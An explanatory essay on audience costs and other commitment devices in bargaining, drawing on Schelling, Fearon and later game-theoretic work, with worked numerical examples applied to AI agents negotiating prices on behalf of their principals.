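# Audience costs as a commitment device for AI agents under observation

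## What an audience cost is and how it could bind an AI negotiator

An audience cost is the loss a negotiator suffers because observers saw it make a commitment and then back down. The term comes from the study of international crises. A president who publicly threatens war and then does nothing may lose votes, allies or office, and a foreign government that knows this has a reason to take the threat seriously. The political scientist James Fearon modeled the idea formally in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), and scholars have since argued about how often such costs arise and whether they influence opponents.

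AI agents have begun to negotiate prices and terms. *The Coasean Singularity*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, defines an AI agent as software that takes in information, reasons and acts for a principal, the person or organisation it works for. If people, firms or other agents can see what an agent announces and what it later accepts, their reaction might hold it to its word, much as voters might hold a president to a public commitment.

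### Why a negotiator would give up the freedom to concede

A negotiator can gain from being held to their word. *An Essay on Bargaining*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1956), explained why, and it became a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. The essay looks at the part of bargaining where more for one side means less for the other. A buyer and a seller usually have a range of prices that both prefer to no deal. Whatever price one of them insists on, the other knows they would accept a worse one if pressed, so no price in the range is a natural stopping point. Schelling wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind ...", and argued that the advantage goes to whoever can visibly give up the ability to retreat.

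In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000, but the seller knows he would go higher. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, and any price above $16,000 would cost him more than the house is worth to him. The buyer no longer needs to bluff, because $16,000 really is the most he would pay, and the seller can either accept it or keep the house.

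Schelling also saw how the seller could undo the bet. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, in which case the third party collects nothing. A bet with one person whom the seller can reach is therefore a poor commitment. Bets with many people would be much harder to undo, and it is harder still to buy off everyone who has heard a public promise.

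Some of the other devices in the essay need no bet. A board of directors can authorise its agent to pay $16,000 and then not meet again for months. Union officials can stir up their members until the officials would lose their posts if they accepted less than $2 an hour. The buyer can also declare his limit so firmly that paying more would wreck his reputation as a bargainer, which is an audience cost, though Schelling didn't call it that. Schelling wrote that "a loud declaration by itself may provide the commitment" if the buyer's paying more would become known and the seller understands all this.

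### Cheap talk, tied hands and sunk costs

A commitment, in this sense, is a step that leaves the party taking it unable to change course later, or worse off if it does. A threat or promise is credible when the other side believes it because carrying it out would be in the speaker's interest when the time came. Sincerity alone doesn't make it credible, because a seller may fully intend to refuse a low offer and still find, once the offer is made, that accepting is more profitable.

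The opposite of a commitment is cheap talk, which Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, define as talk that does not directly affect anyone's payoffs. Cheap talk can still inform. In one of their examples an employer has a demanding job and an easy one to fill, and the applicant would be happiest in whichever suits her ability. She has no reason to lie, so the employer can believe her. Change the example so that she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, and her statement tells the employer nothing. Haggling over a price is mostly like the changed example, since every seller would like the buyer to think that the price can go no lower. (Mostly, because the two sides also share an interest in reaching some deal, and talk can matter in bargaining for that reason. People also seem to lie less than game theory predicts.)

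Talk becomes a firmer commitment when a cost is attached to it. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for a leader to attach one. Tying hands means making a statement or taking a step that is costly only if the leader later backs down, and audience costs are the standard example. Sinking costs means incurring a cost immediately that cannot be recovered whatever happens next, as when a state spends money on mobilising troops. Burning money is the pure form. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, sorts the two by when the signaller incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what the signaller does next. Real cases are often mixed. Mobilisation, for example, uses up money and also makes a retreat embarrassing.

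A negotiator who ties its hands loses nothing if the other side gives way, whereas a sunk cost is gone regardless. Tying hands also changes the negotiator's later choice, which sinking a cost does not. A seller who has burned money still prefers a low price to no sale, so burning it can help only by persuading the buyer that the seller already had high resolve, meaning a willingness to fight, or to walk away without a deal, rather than concede.

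### A seller, a buyer and a public floor

Suppose an agent is selling an item worth 60 to its principal. The buyer values the item at 100, so any price in between leaves both sides better off, and they have 40 units of gain to divide. The agent announces publicly that it will not go below 80, and the buyer then offers 70.

Suppose refusing ends the negotiation. Accepting then earns the agent's principal 70 − 60 = 10, and refusing earns 0. If breaking the announcement has no further consequences, the agent should accept, and a buyer who can work this out will ignore the announcement. Now suppose breaking it carries a penalty *c*. Accepting earns 10 − *c* and refusing still earns 0, so the announcement binds only if *c* is greater than 10. A buyer who knows that *c* is greater than 10 will have to raise the offer to 80, which still leaves the buyer 20 better off than no deal. The seller's principal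 gains 20 instead of 10, and the agent never incurs the penalty.

Tomz (2009), in *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs*, makes the same comparison for a military crisis. One leader issues an ultimatum, the other resists, and the first must then fight or back down. The ultimatum is credible only if the domestic reaction to backing down, which Tomz calls *d*, would leave the leader worse off than war. It might not, because citizens may see bluffing as sensible, which puts *d* at zero, or even reward the leader for trying.

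The threshold of 10 applies only to an offer of 70. The penalty has to exceed 15 for the seller to refuse 75, and 19 for it to refuse 79. If observers punish a small retreat as hard as a large one, an audience cost of 12 would raise the lowest price worth accepting from 60 to 72. The seller would then refuse 70, but a well-informed buyer could still avoid paying 80 by offering slightly more than 72. For the seller to refuse every offer below 80, the penalty has to be at least 20, the full gain it would make at that price. Schelling's house-buyer meets this condition, since his $5,000 forfeit is larger than the $4,000 he stood to gain at $16,000.

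So the size of the cost matters, and a token penalty may do nothing. Similarly, in Quek's experiments on how people judge such signals, tied-hands signals with a low cost were no more credible than costless ones, while a high cost raised credibility sharply.

### Three conditions

The announcement of 80 can work through an audience only if the audience will see both the commitment and any retreat from it, and will punish the negotiator for retreating. The opponent must also know this beforehand.

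Each condition can fail separately. Suppose that observers would impose a penalty of 15 if they caught the agent selling below 80. If the sale price is confidential, they hear the announcement but never learn of the sale at 70, so the agent concedes without penalty. Schelling was explicit that the device fails if either the initial offer or the final outcome is secret. If the observers see the sale but impose no penalty, or a penalty of only 4, the agent still does better by accepting 70 than by refusing. The result is worse if the only thing missing is the buyer's knowledge of the penalty. The buyer then takes the announcement for a bluff and keeps offering 70, and the agent refuses because accepting would leave it at −5. If the buyer walks away, both sides lose a sale that would have given the buyer 30 and the seller's principal 10.

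Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, gives a similar list for political leaders. A domestic group must have the means and the incentive to coordinate in punishing the leader, it must think backing down after a threat is worse than conceding without having made one, and outsiders must be able to observe that punishment is possible. She uses the list to argue that the audience need not be an electorate, because a party elite or military junta that can remove its leader can also meet these conditions. This matters for AI agents because they face no voters. Any audience they have would consist of trading partners, the firm that runs the marketplace, their own principals or other agents. That audience would have to be able to hurt someone whose losses the agent takes into account.

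The middle item on Weeks's list also determines what to measure. Fearon made the point in *“Credibility” is not everything but it's not nothing either* (2013), a post on the politics blog The Monkey Cage, while Barack Obama was deciding whether to act on his "red line" over chemical weapons in Syria. A president may have paid an audience cost even if the public is glad he stayed out of a war. The test is whether he would rather never have made the threat than have made it and backed down. For the seller, the right comparison is between an agent that sells at 70 after announcing 80 and one that sells at 70 having announced nothing.

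The same post points to a tension in commentators' advice to presidents, which is never to draw a red line they will not enforce and never to use force merely for credibility. But if leaders always decided on present interests alone, other states would learn almost nothing from their earlier statements. A seller faces the same tension, because the penalty that makes its floor of 80 believable will also make it turn down 70 when 70 is the best offer it can get.

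### What AI agents already negotiate

Much of this bargaining still takes place in experiments, but some of it involves real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, without human intervention once bargaining began, and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Stronger models got better prices, but instructions to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports on more than 180,000 negotiations between agents whose prompts came from competitors, who MIT Sloan says were from more than 40 countries. It concludes that principles from human negotiation theory still matter when both sides are machines. *PieArena* (2026) finds that frontier agents perform at the level of MBA students on business-school cases. But agents can be unreliable. Stanford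 HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes one that paid $900 for an iPhone on behalf of a buyer who had hoped to spend $500.

None of this is public commitment yet. The asking prices in Project Deal were ordinary opening positions. One agent asked $40 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $35, and Anthropic describes no penalty for dropping below an asking price.

### Four positions on public commitment

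There are four positions on whether such a penalty would be worth having. One view, derived from Schelling and Fearon, is that public commitment binds. On this view, an agent can make the floor of 80 credible by staking its reputation in front of the right observers, and a record of what agents announce and accept would give them an ability to commit that they now lack.

Sceptics reply that audience costs are too small or too rare to matter. Several political scientists have searched the history of crises and found little evidence of them. If audiences seldom punish presidents for empty threats, they are unlikely to punish a shopping agent for them.

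Others accept that publicity binds but think it makes bargaining worse. If the buyer has publicly sworn to pay no more than 70 and the seller has publicly sworn to take no less than 80, no price satisfies both and they lose the whole gain of 40. Schelling listed stalemate among the risks of public commitment, and noted that parties who both fear stalemate may agree to bargain in secret.

The last position is that software has better ways to bind itself than an audience. A human negotiator stakes a reputation partly because nothing firmer is available, but a programmer might write the floor of 80 into an agent's instructions and let the buyer verify that nobody can change them in time. Schelling's board of directors bound its human agent in much the same way by being out of reach for months. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to make enforcing commitments far cheaper. If they are right,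 relying on an audience may be needlessly indirect.

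## How the price of retreat can make a threat credible

In Fearon's 1994 model, an international crisis is a war of attrition, in which two states want the same prize and each tries to outlast the other. At every moment, each leader can attack, back down, or hold out in public a little longer. If either attacks, they fight a war. If one backs down, the other takes the prize, and the leader who backed down suffers an audience cost, which grows the longer the confrontation lasts. Each leader knows how bad a war would be for their own side but can only guess how bad it would be for the other.

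Özyurt (2014), in *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*, suggests that audience costs grow because a leader who stands firm for longer convinces more people of their resolve, at home and abroad, and so has more to lose by giving in.

### What each side learns by waiting

Suppose the prize is worth 12 to each state, and both leaders know that a war would leave each side 12 worse off than if the dispute had never arisen. The first leader's audience cost grows by 3 a week and the second leader's by 2. After four weeks the first leader would lose as much by retreating as by fighting, and from then on would rather fight. The second leader reaches that point only after six weeks. If the crisis lasts four weeks, the second leader therefore has to concede and incurs an audience cost of 8. Conceding on the first day would avoid that audience cost, so the second leader concedes then,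 and the state whose audience cost grows faster gets the prize without a crisis.

Crises drag on in the model because leaders do not know each other's cost of war. Suppose each leader's cost is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 20. A leader with a low cost of war will never back down, because the audience cost will exceed it before the crisis ends. A leader with a high cost of war will eventually back down, but until then wants to appear to have a low one. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy, nobody backs down after a certain point, which is four weeks with these numbers. By then the first leader's audience cost has reached 12, and there is a 60% chance that the first state's cost of war is lower than that. The second leader's audience cost has reached only 8, so the corresponding chance for the second state is 40%.

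Leaders who are going to back down do so at unpredictable times, at a rate that must leave the other side just willing to wait. Özyurt derives this rate as *c*/(*v* + *ct*), where *v* is the value of the prize, *t* is the time since the crisis began and *c* is the rate at which the *other* side's audience cost grows. Waiting adds to that cost, but if the opponent backs down in the meantime, the side that waited gains the prize and avoids the accumulated audience cost of *ct*. In the example, the second leader initially backs down at a rate of 3/12, or 25% a week, and the first at 2/12, or about 17%. The second leader also has a 20% chance of backing down at the very start. Each side can then draw conclusions from the fact that the other has not backed down.

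| Time | Chance that the first leader will never back down, as the second sees it | Chance that the second leader will never back down, as the first sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the crisis | 60% | 40% |
| Just after it starts | 60% | 50% |
| Week 2 | 80% | 75% |
| Week 4 | 100% | 100% |

If both leaders are still holding out after four weeks, which happens 24% of the time, each knows that the other prefers war to retreat, and they fight. They could not have learned this from speeches alone, because a leader who dreads war would give the same speeches. The growing penalty for retreat gradually makes such leaders back down.

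In Fearon's model, relative audience costs directly affect who backs down once a crisis has begun, and the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to do so. Publicly visible differences in military strength, or in how much each side cares about the prize, have no direct effect. Fearon assumed that democracies have stronger domestic audiences, an assumption Weeks later disputed. He therefore expected democracies to signal their intentions more credibly and clearly than authoritarian states, and thought this might ease the security dilemma between democracies, in which each state's efforts to protect itself alarm the other. He also expected crises between democracies to take fewer steps to resolve, because audience costs soon grow large enough to show who is serious.

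Özyurt found an exception by changing one assumption. In this version, some leaders are stubborn and never back down, whatever the cost of war or the value of the prize. If such leaders are common enough, a fast-growing audience cost becomes a disadvantage. A state whose opponent's audience costs grow quickly has to quit at a faster rate, as in the example, so holding out earns it a reputation for stubbornness sooner. When the prize is worth as much as a war would cost, the faster-growing audience cost helps only if each side initially thinks the other is less than 50% likely to be stubborn.

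The harm comes from how fast the cost grows. If two states' costs grow equally fast, the one whose cost starts higher always has the advantage. A fixed penalty for an AI agent that sells below its announced minimum price would not cause this harm, because it applies in full from the moment of the announcement.

### Tying hands against sinking costs

Fearon's 1997 paper compares leaders who tie their hands by creating audience costs with leaders who sink costs by spending money on a signal. In equilibrium neither kind bluffs by sending the signal and then giving way when challenged.

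When a leader signals by tying their hands, one who will fight never expects to incur the audience cost, and so expects to lose nothing by raising it. This leader can raise it until anyone planning to back down would lose by copying the signal. An opponent who sees a smaller audience cost than that has reason to suspect a bluff, and a bluffer who knows this has no reason to try.

Leaders also do better on average by tying their hands, because a threat that works carries no penalty. But the ability to tie their hands raises the risk of war, because a leader who would otherwise have conceded may have to fight if the opponent attacks anyway.

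Fearon noted that the result left a puzzle, since the logic that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to operate in every real crisis. One possible explanation is that real signals seldom work in only one way. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) modeled mobilisation as a signal that costs money whatever happens and also ties hands by raising the chance of winning a war. Bluffing can occur in equilibrium in that model. Another possibility is that leaders cannot raise the audience cost as far as the argument requires.

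### A defender, a challenger and a limited audience cost

Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, work out what happens when there is a ceiling on the cost. A defender holds an object that a challenger wants. The object is worth either 0.8 or 3 to the defender, who alone knows which. The challenger's own value for it is also private. The game has three moves:

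1. The defender chooses an audience cost *s*, from zero up to the largest amount available.
2. The challenger sees *s* and decides whether to attack.
3. If the challenger attacks, the defender fights or concedes.

In the paper's numerical illustration the defender wins a war with probability 0.6, and war costs the defender 1.5 and the challenger 0.4. That gives these payoffs:

| Outcome | Defender | Challenger |
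|---|---|---|
| No attack | Its value for the object (0.8 or 3) | 0 |
| Attack, and the defender fights | 0.6 × its value − 1.5 | 0.4 × its value − 0.4 |
| Attack, and the defender concedes | −*s* | Its value for the object |

In the version with sunk costs, the defender loses *s* in every row, and conceding carries no further penalty.

A defender who values the object at 3 is resolved, because it expects 0.3 from a war and would get zero by conceding without having sent a signal. One who values the object at 0.8 is unresolved, because it expects −1.02 from a war and would rather concede. A challenger would always attack if it knew the defender would concede. If it knew the defender would fight, it would attack only if it valued the object at more than 1, because only then does 0.4 times that value exceed the 0.4 it loses by fighting.

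Much depends on the proportion of challengers who would be deterred if they were sure to meet resistance, which Sawada and colleagues call *F*₁. These are the challengers whose values are at or below 1. If values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2.5, *F*₁ is 2/5, and the other 3/5 of challengers will attack anyway. If the range is 0 to 1.5, *F*₁ is 2/3, and only 1/3 will.

### Two ways in which a large cost works

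The largest available cost has to reach a threshold, *s*\*, for the signal to do its full work. The threshold is the smaller of two amounts:

*s*\* = min { 1.5 − 0.6 × 0.8 , *F*₁/(1 − *F*₁) × 0.8 }

The first amount is 1.02. An unresolved defender who would lose at least that much by conceding does no worse by fighting. The second is the loss at which an unresolved defender stops bluffing that it is resolved. A bluffing defender keeps the object, worth 0.8, if the certainty of a fight would deter the challenger, and loses *s* if the challenger attacks anyway.

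When *F*₁ is 2/5, the threshold is the second amount, 8/15, or about 0.53. The largest available cost in the illustration, 0.6, exceeds it. A bluffer who created a cost of 0.6 would keep the object 40% of the time and incur the penalty the other 60%, for an average of 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.6 = −0.04, which is worse than the zero from staying quiet and conceding. So only the resolved defender sends the signal, and the challenger can tell the two apart. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium.

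The resolved defender never incurs the audience cost of 0.6, because it fights whenever a challenger attacks. To achieve the same separation with sunk costs, it would have to spend at least 0.32, which it could not recover. The minimum audience cost is higher, at 0.53, because a bluffer incurs it only when the challenger attacks. If the defender is equally likely to be resolved or unresolved, its average payoff is 0.69 with the audience cost and 0.53 with the smallest sufficient sunk cost. The probability of war is 0.3 in both cases, since war happens only when a resolved defender meets a challenger that nothing would deter. The theory is at its most attractive here, because the audience cost conveys the same information as the sunk cost without the loss or any extra risk of war.

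The second way is available when *F*₁ is 2/3, provided the defender can create a cost of 1.02 or more. An unresolved defender that creates a cost this large will fight any attacker. It has a reason to commit itself like this because it can expect 2/3 × 0.8 − 1/3 × 1.02, or about 0.19, which is more than the zero it would get by staying quiet and conceding. Both kinds of defender create the cost and both will fight, so the challenger no longer needs to know which one it faces. Similarly, for the seller with the floor of 80, a penalty of 20 changed what the agent would accept without giving the buyer any new information about what the item was worth to the seller's principal.

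Locking in makes war more likely than it would be under sunk costs. At even odds, the probability of war is 1/3 rather than 1/6, because unresolved defenders fight wars they would otherwise have avoided by conceding.

### What happens when the ceiling is too low

With *F*₁ still at 2/3, the threshold is 1.02. If the ceiling is again 0.6, an unresolved defender will no longer fight, but it can no longer resist bluffing either. If challengers took the signal as proof of resolve, a bluffer would keep the object two times in three and lose 0.6 the third time, for an average of 0.33. The signal therefore can't completely separate resolved defenders from unresolved ones. But if every unresolved defender bluffed, challengers would learn nothing from the signal, and enough of them would attack to make bluffing a loss on average.

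The outcome lies between these two, in what is called a semi-separating equilibrium. Unresolved defenders bluff just often enough for bluffing to break even. The break-even condition determines how many challengers hold back:

- If a fraction *x* of challengers stay away after seeing the signal, a bluffer expects 0.8*x* − 0.6(1 − *x*). This is zero when *x* is 3/7.
- With values spread evenly from 0 to 1.5, a fraction of 3/7 stays away if those with values up to about 0.64 do.
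- A challenger with that value is indifferent about attacking if it thinks there is a 9/11 chance, or about 82%, that the defender will fight.
- If the odds were even to begin with, the signal raises the chance to 9/11 only if unresolved defenders send it 2/9 of the time, or about 22%.

Challengers now attack 4/7 of the time when they see the signal. Half of defenders are resolved, and they always send the signal and always fight, so the probability of war is 2/7 (about 0.29), compared with 1/6 (about 0.17) under sunk costs. Challengers who value the object at between 0.64 and 1 start the additional wars. They would leave a defender alone if they were sure it would fight, but they attack because it might be bluffing.

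Comparing different ceilings at even odds, with *F*₁ still at 2/3, brings out a stranger result.

| Largest available audience cost | What the unresolved defender does | Defender's average payoff | Probability of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Has no signal to send; concedes if attacked | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 0.19 | Always bluffs | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | Bluffs 22% of the time | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| 1.02 or more | Sends the signal and fights | 1.15 | 0.33 |
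| (Sunk costs instead) | Stays quiet and concedes | 0.78 | 0.17 |

A defender who can create a small audience cost is worse off than one who can create none. With a ceiling of 0.19 on that cost, every unresolved defender bluffs, so challengers attack 81% of the time, about as often as they would without the signal, and the bluffers now incur a penalty too. The ceiling has to rise to about 0.26 before the defender does better than it would with no audience.

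A resolved defender will use whatever audience cost is available, even a small one, because it never incurs the cost and always gains by looking more resolved. An unresolved defender then can't leave the cost unused without revealing its lack of resolve. In this model, a token penalty is therefore worse than none, at least for an agent whose opponent is unsure how firm it is, whereas the first section's arithmetic suggested only that such a penalty might do nothing for an AI seller.

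Which signal is better for the defender also depends on the ceiling. On these figures, audience costs always give the defender a higher average payoff than sunk costs once the ceiling passes about 0.71. With a ceiling of 0.6, sunk costs are better unless the challenger starts out at least 85% sure that the defender is resolved. Audience costs carry a higher risk of war than sunk costs in every case except complete separation, where the risk is the same. Sawada and colleagues also propose a cheaper version of sunk costs, in which the defender commits to a signalling rule before it learns its own resolve.

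Fearon's case for public commitment holds in this model, but the audience cost must be large, and how large depends on what the negotiator could gain by going back on its word. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about public promises by the US government not to exploit a decisive lead in advanced AI. Other states might think the gains from breaking such a promise are enormous, so making it credible could require penalties far larger than typical audience costs. International audience costs might even become negligible, though probably not zero. Commitment is easier for an AI agent haggling over a used phone, because an ordinary penalty could easily exceed everything it might gain by conceding.

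### Why an audience would punish

The audience in this model makes no decisions, so it is not a player, and *s* is what the defender loses if it creates the cost and then concedes. The model assumes that the audience sees and punishes every retreat, however good the reasons, and that the challenger knows exactly how large the penalty will be. It also assumes that the audience doesn't punish a defender for making the threat or for fighting a disastrous war. This makes *s* a pure inconsistency cost, a punishment only for failing to carry out a threat.

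A threat gains credibility this way only if the audience would want to punish the leader for backing down, and it isn't obvious that real audiences would. Removing the leader afterward will not recover the prize, and voters may be relieved to have avoided a war.

In *International Crises and Domestic Politics*, Smith (1998) gives voters a reason to punish leaders who break promises. The model assumes that leaders differ in ability and that ability affects how crises turn out. Voters cannot see ability directly, so they judge it by results. In equilibrium, only the least competent leaders make promises that they fail to keep. Voters therefore infer from a broken promise that their leader is a poor one, and the leader loses votes. Because voters are simply choosing whom they want in charge next, they don't have to care about honesty or national honour, or carry out a punishment that they would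 rather skip. The penalty depends on domestic conditions, since a leader who is certain to win or certain to lose the next election has little to fear from looking incompetent.

Fearon suggested a different reason in 1994. If citizens could write a contract for the leader who conducts their foreign policy, they would want to commit to punishing that leader for escalating and then retreating. Whether they would want this depends on what the retreat is compared with.

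Suppose a country holds half of some resource and its leader can leave things as they are or demand more. If the leader makes a demand, the rival offers a settlement or goes to war, and the leader can accept the offer or fight. The leader has private information about the chance of winning, while voters see only whether there was a demand, a settlement or a war. A rival who believes that only strong leaders, those likely to win, make demands will offer generous settlements. But generous settlements lead weak leaders to make demands too, and the rival then stops being generous. Voters can prevent this by making a leader who settles less likely to keep office than one who made no demand, and doing so is worthwhile however destructive war is.

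But voters would not always want to punish settling more than fighting. A leader usually suffers less from a war than the public does, and may be too ready to start one. Suppose war would cost each country a tenth of the resource, the leader bears only half as much of that cost as the public, and keeping office is worth as much to the leader as the whole resource. One of the best schemes for the voters is then to always re-elect a leader who made no demand, and to re-elect one who settled with probability 0.8 and one who fought with probability 0.75. If war would cost each country three tenths of the resource instead, the voters still always re-elect a leader who made no demand, but the probability falls to 0.6 for one who settled and 0.65 for one who fought. Settling is now the worst outcome for the leader's career, so the rival has to make an offer good enough that every leader accepts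 it, and no war takes place.

Under the first of these schemes, a leader who backs down fares worse than one who never made a demand, so the scheme contains an audience cost by the test that surveys usually apply. That makes leaders choosier about starting crises, so a rival can still infer something about a leader's strength from a demand. But once the crisis is under way, the leader is more likely to keep office after a settlement than after a war, so the audience pushes the leader to give in.

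## The case that publicity makes bargaining worse

So far, only the seller has made a public commitment, to a floor of 80. Now suppose the buyer's agent also has an audience and announces that it will pay no more than 65. The item is still worth 60 to the seller and 100 to the buyer, and they would trade at 70 without any announcements.

| Who commits in public | Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
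|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70 | 10 | 30 |
| Seller only (floor of 80) | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Buyer only (cap of 65) | 65 | 5 | 35 |
| Both | No sale | 0 | 0 |

These figures depend on penalties large enough to hold each side to its announcement, 20 for the seller and 35 for the buyer. Either side gains by committing alone, but if both commit, there is no sale and they lose the whole gain of 40. Smaller penalties might save the sale. If the buyer's penalty were 15, the buyer would rather pay 80 and accept the penalty, ending up 5 ahead, than walk away with nothing.

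### Why both sides make public demands

Leventoğlu and Tarar (2005), in *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining*, modeled negotiators who can make public demands before talks begin and who incur political costs at home if they back down. If only one negotiator makes such a demand, that negotiator gains leverage. But when both would incur similar costs, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other does, each does better by making a high public demand, yet both would do better if neither made one.

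The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the penalties are milder than in the table above. The table isn't quite one, because a seller who knows that the buyer has already committed to 65 should stay quiet and take the gain of 5. Suppose instead that each side loses half a unit for every unit by which the price misses its announcement, and that they settle on the price that maximises the product of their gains, the standard Nash solution for equally strong bargainers. Without announcements, that price is 80. If only the seller commits, its best announcement is a floor of 84, and if only the buyer commits, its best is a cap of 76. Either would get the price it announced.

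| | Buyer stays quiet | Buyer announces a cap of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller stays quiet** | Seller 20, buyer 20 | Seller 16, buyer 24 |
| **Seller announces a floor of 84** | Seller 24, buyer 16 | Seller 18, buyer 18 |

If both announce, they still trade at 80, and each takes a penalty of 2 for missing its target by 4. By announcing, the seller gets 24 instead of 20 if the buyer stays quiet, and 18 instead of 16 if the buyer also announces. The same is true for the buyer, so both announce, and each ends up 2 worse off than if both had stayed quiet.

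Leventoğlu and Tarar see this as a reason for secret negotiations. If nobody at home hears the opening demands, neither side can use them as leverage or be punished for dropping them.

The same two political scientists, Tarar and Leventoğlu, later showed in *Limited Audience Costs in International Crises* (2013) that modest audience costs can make war less likely by giving a leader bargaining leverage, even without revealing anything about the leader's resolve. The seller in the first section gained similar leverage from a penalty of 12, which raised the seller's lowest acceptable price from 60 to 72. The harm in the 2005 model comes from two sides using this leverage against each other.

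### What secrecy can achieve

Secrecy can also make it easier for the other side to give way. Fearon's audience costs make a public threat more credible than a private one, but the target must also respond to it in front of an audience. In *Efficient Secrecy*, Kurizaki (2007) models a crisis in which both leaders have domestic audiences and shows that a private threat of limited credibility can be as compelling as a fully credible public one.

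For example, suppose a state holds some territory. Compared with giving it up quietly, keeping it would leave the state 10 better off and a war would leave it 20 worse off. The state should then give way to a private threat if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the threat is real. If the threat is public and giving way would leave the state's leader 15 worse off at home, the leader should hold out unless the chance is more than five in six. So a private threat can work while being much less believable than a public one would need to be.

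Kurizaki's historical case is the Alaska Boundary Dispute, in which Theodore Roosevelt's government pressed Britain in private over the border between Alaska and Canada. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats in International Crises* reports a survey experiment in which 1,203 US citizens judged that both public and private threats made a country more likely to stand firm. Public threats raised that expectation only slightly more than private ones.

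The encyclopedia article *Audience cost* summarises other uses of secrecy described by the political scientists Austin Carson and Keren Yarhi-Milo. In Carson's account, a government that keeps a military operation secret avoids pressure from its own public to escalate it, and its adversary can take the secrecy as a sign that it means to keep the operation limited. In Yarhi-Milo's account of secret agreements between adversaries, a leader who offers terms that people at home would oppose sends a costly signal of seriousness, because the other state could reveal the offer to them.

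An AI agent could use secrecy as Yarhi-Milo describes by giving the other side a signed record of a concession that its principal would not want competitors to see. It could also use secrecy as Kurizaki describes, by accepting 70 privately so that later buyers don't learn that it gives in.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. According to a Tufts University report on a talk about diplomacy by the scholar Troitskiy, early confidential talks can widen the range of possible agreements. But if they go on too long, the public may feel blindsided by the result and refuse to ratify it. One side may also leak selectively, and mediators who cannot say who is obstructing a deal may get the blame for the lack of progress.

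### Do higher audience costs cause more conflict?

Higher audience costs could lead to more conflict or less. A state that can commit itself may be more willing to start a dispute, but its opponents may be more careful. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, estimated both effects from monthly records of military threats and attacks between 179 pairs of countries from 1993 to 2007.

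In Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's model, each country chooses every month between peace, a threat and an attack. It pays an audience cost if it de-escalates a dispute while its opponent does not. The researchers looked for the audience costs that best explained how often each country started disputes and backed out of them, after allowing for things like trade and military strength. For each case, meaning one country's dealings with one opponent, they then calculated how behaviour would change if that country's cost rose slightly.

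| Effect of raising one country's audience cost | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| It backs down less often | 78% |
| Its opponent backs down more often | 75% |
| It starts disputes more often | 81% |
| Its opponent starts disputes less often | 84% |
| The two countries are more often at peace in the long run | 65% |

Higher audience costs usually make a country more aggressive, but in about two thirds of cases the opponent's caution outweighs this. If both countries' costs rise by the same amount, peace becomes more likely in 80% of pairs. This is evidence against the view that audience costs generally make conflict worse, although they do in a sizeable minority of cases. These shares don't measure how large each change is. The estimates also depend on the model, and some of what it measures as audience costs could be other reasons for standing firm.

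Even if audience costs are good for peace overall, they may be bad for the state that has them, as in Özyurt's model with stubborn leaders. In that model, a faster-growing audience cost becomes a disadvantage when the chance that a leader is stubborn exceeds *v*/(*v* + *w*), where *v* is the value of the prize and *w* is the loss from war. If the loss from war is three times the value of the prize, this threshold is only 25%.

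Özyurt suggests this could explain why leaders use public threats selectively. Britain made only mild threats to Iran in the Abadan Crisis of 1951 but gave Argentina serious warnings over the Falkland Islands in 1982.

### Ways to retreat

Leaders can sometimes escape a public commitment, which matters because the commitment may otherwise be too strong. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager finds that US presidents can control the size of their audience costs before fighting starts, and can make these costs so large that the presidents have an incentive to fight wars they will not win.

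Leaders who back down can justify the retreat, for example by citing new information, and survey experiments suggest that a good excuse reduces the punishment. They can also let someone else make the concession. *Legitimizing Dispute Settlement* (Allee and Huth 2006) found that leaders in territorial disputes were more likely to turn to arbitration or a court when they expected heavy political damage from conceding territory themselves. A legal ruling lets them tell voters that they are obeying the law and that the decision was not theirs.

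But an escape route that the other side knows about also weakens the original commitment, making it only as strong as the smallest penalty the agent could end up with. Suppose the seller's agent would normally face a penalty of 20 for going below 80, but could cut that to 5 by pointing to a scratch it had not noticed before. A buyer who expects this excuse needs to offer only slightly more than 65.

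Arbitration has a similar problem. If the seller has announced 80 and the buyer 65, an arbitrator who splits the difference would set a price of 72.50 and preserve the whole gain of 40. But if the seller knows the arbitrator will do this, it does better to announce 90, which would raise the price to 77.50. The buyer has the same reason to announce less than 65. An arbitrator who ignored the announcements and looked only at the item's market value would avoid this, but the announcements would then have no effect on the price.

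The best escape route would therefore let a negotiator out when both sides are stuck, but not merely when the other side pushes. This is hard to arrange if either side can cause the deadlock by making a more extreme demand.

### The same power serves promises and threats

Hammond and colleagues (2025) raise a similar worry about AI agents in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They expect people to want agents that can make credible commitments, because such agents could cooperate where there is little trust. For instance, an agent that is certain to erase private information after using it would be easier to trust than a person, who cannot forget at will. But they call the ability "dual-use", because an agent that can make credible promises may also be able to make credible threats.

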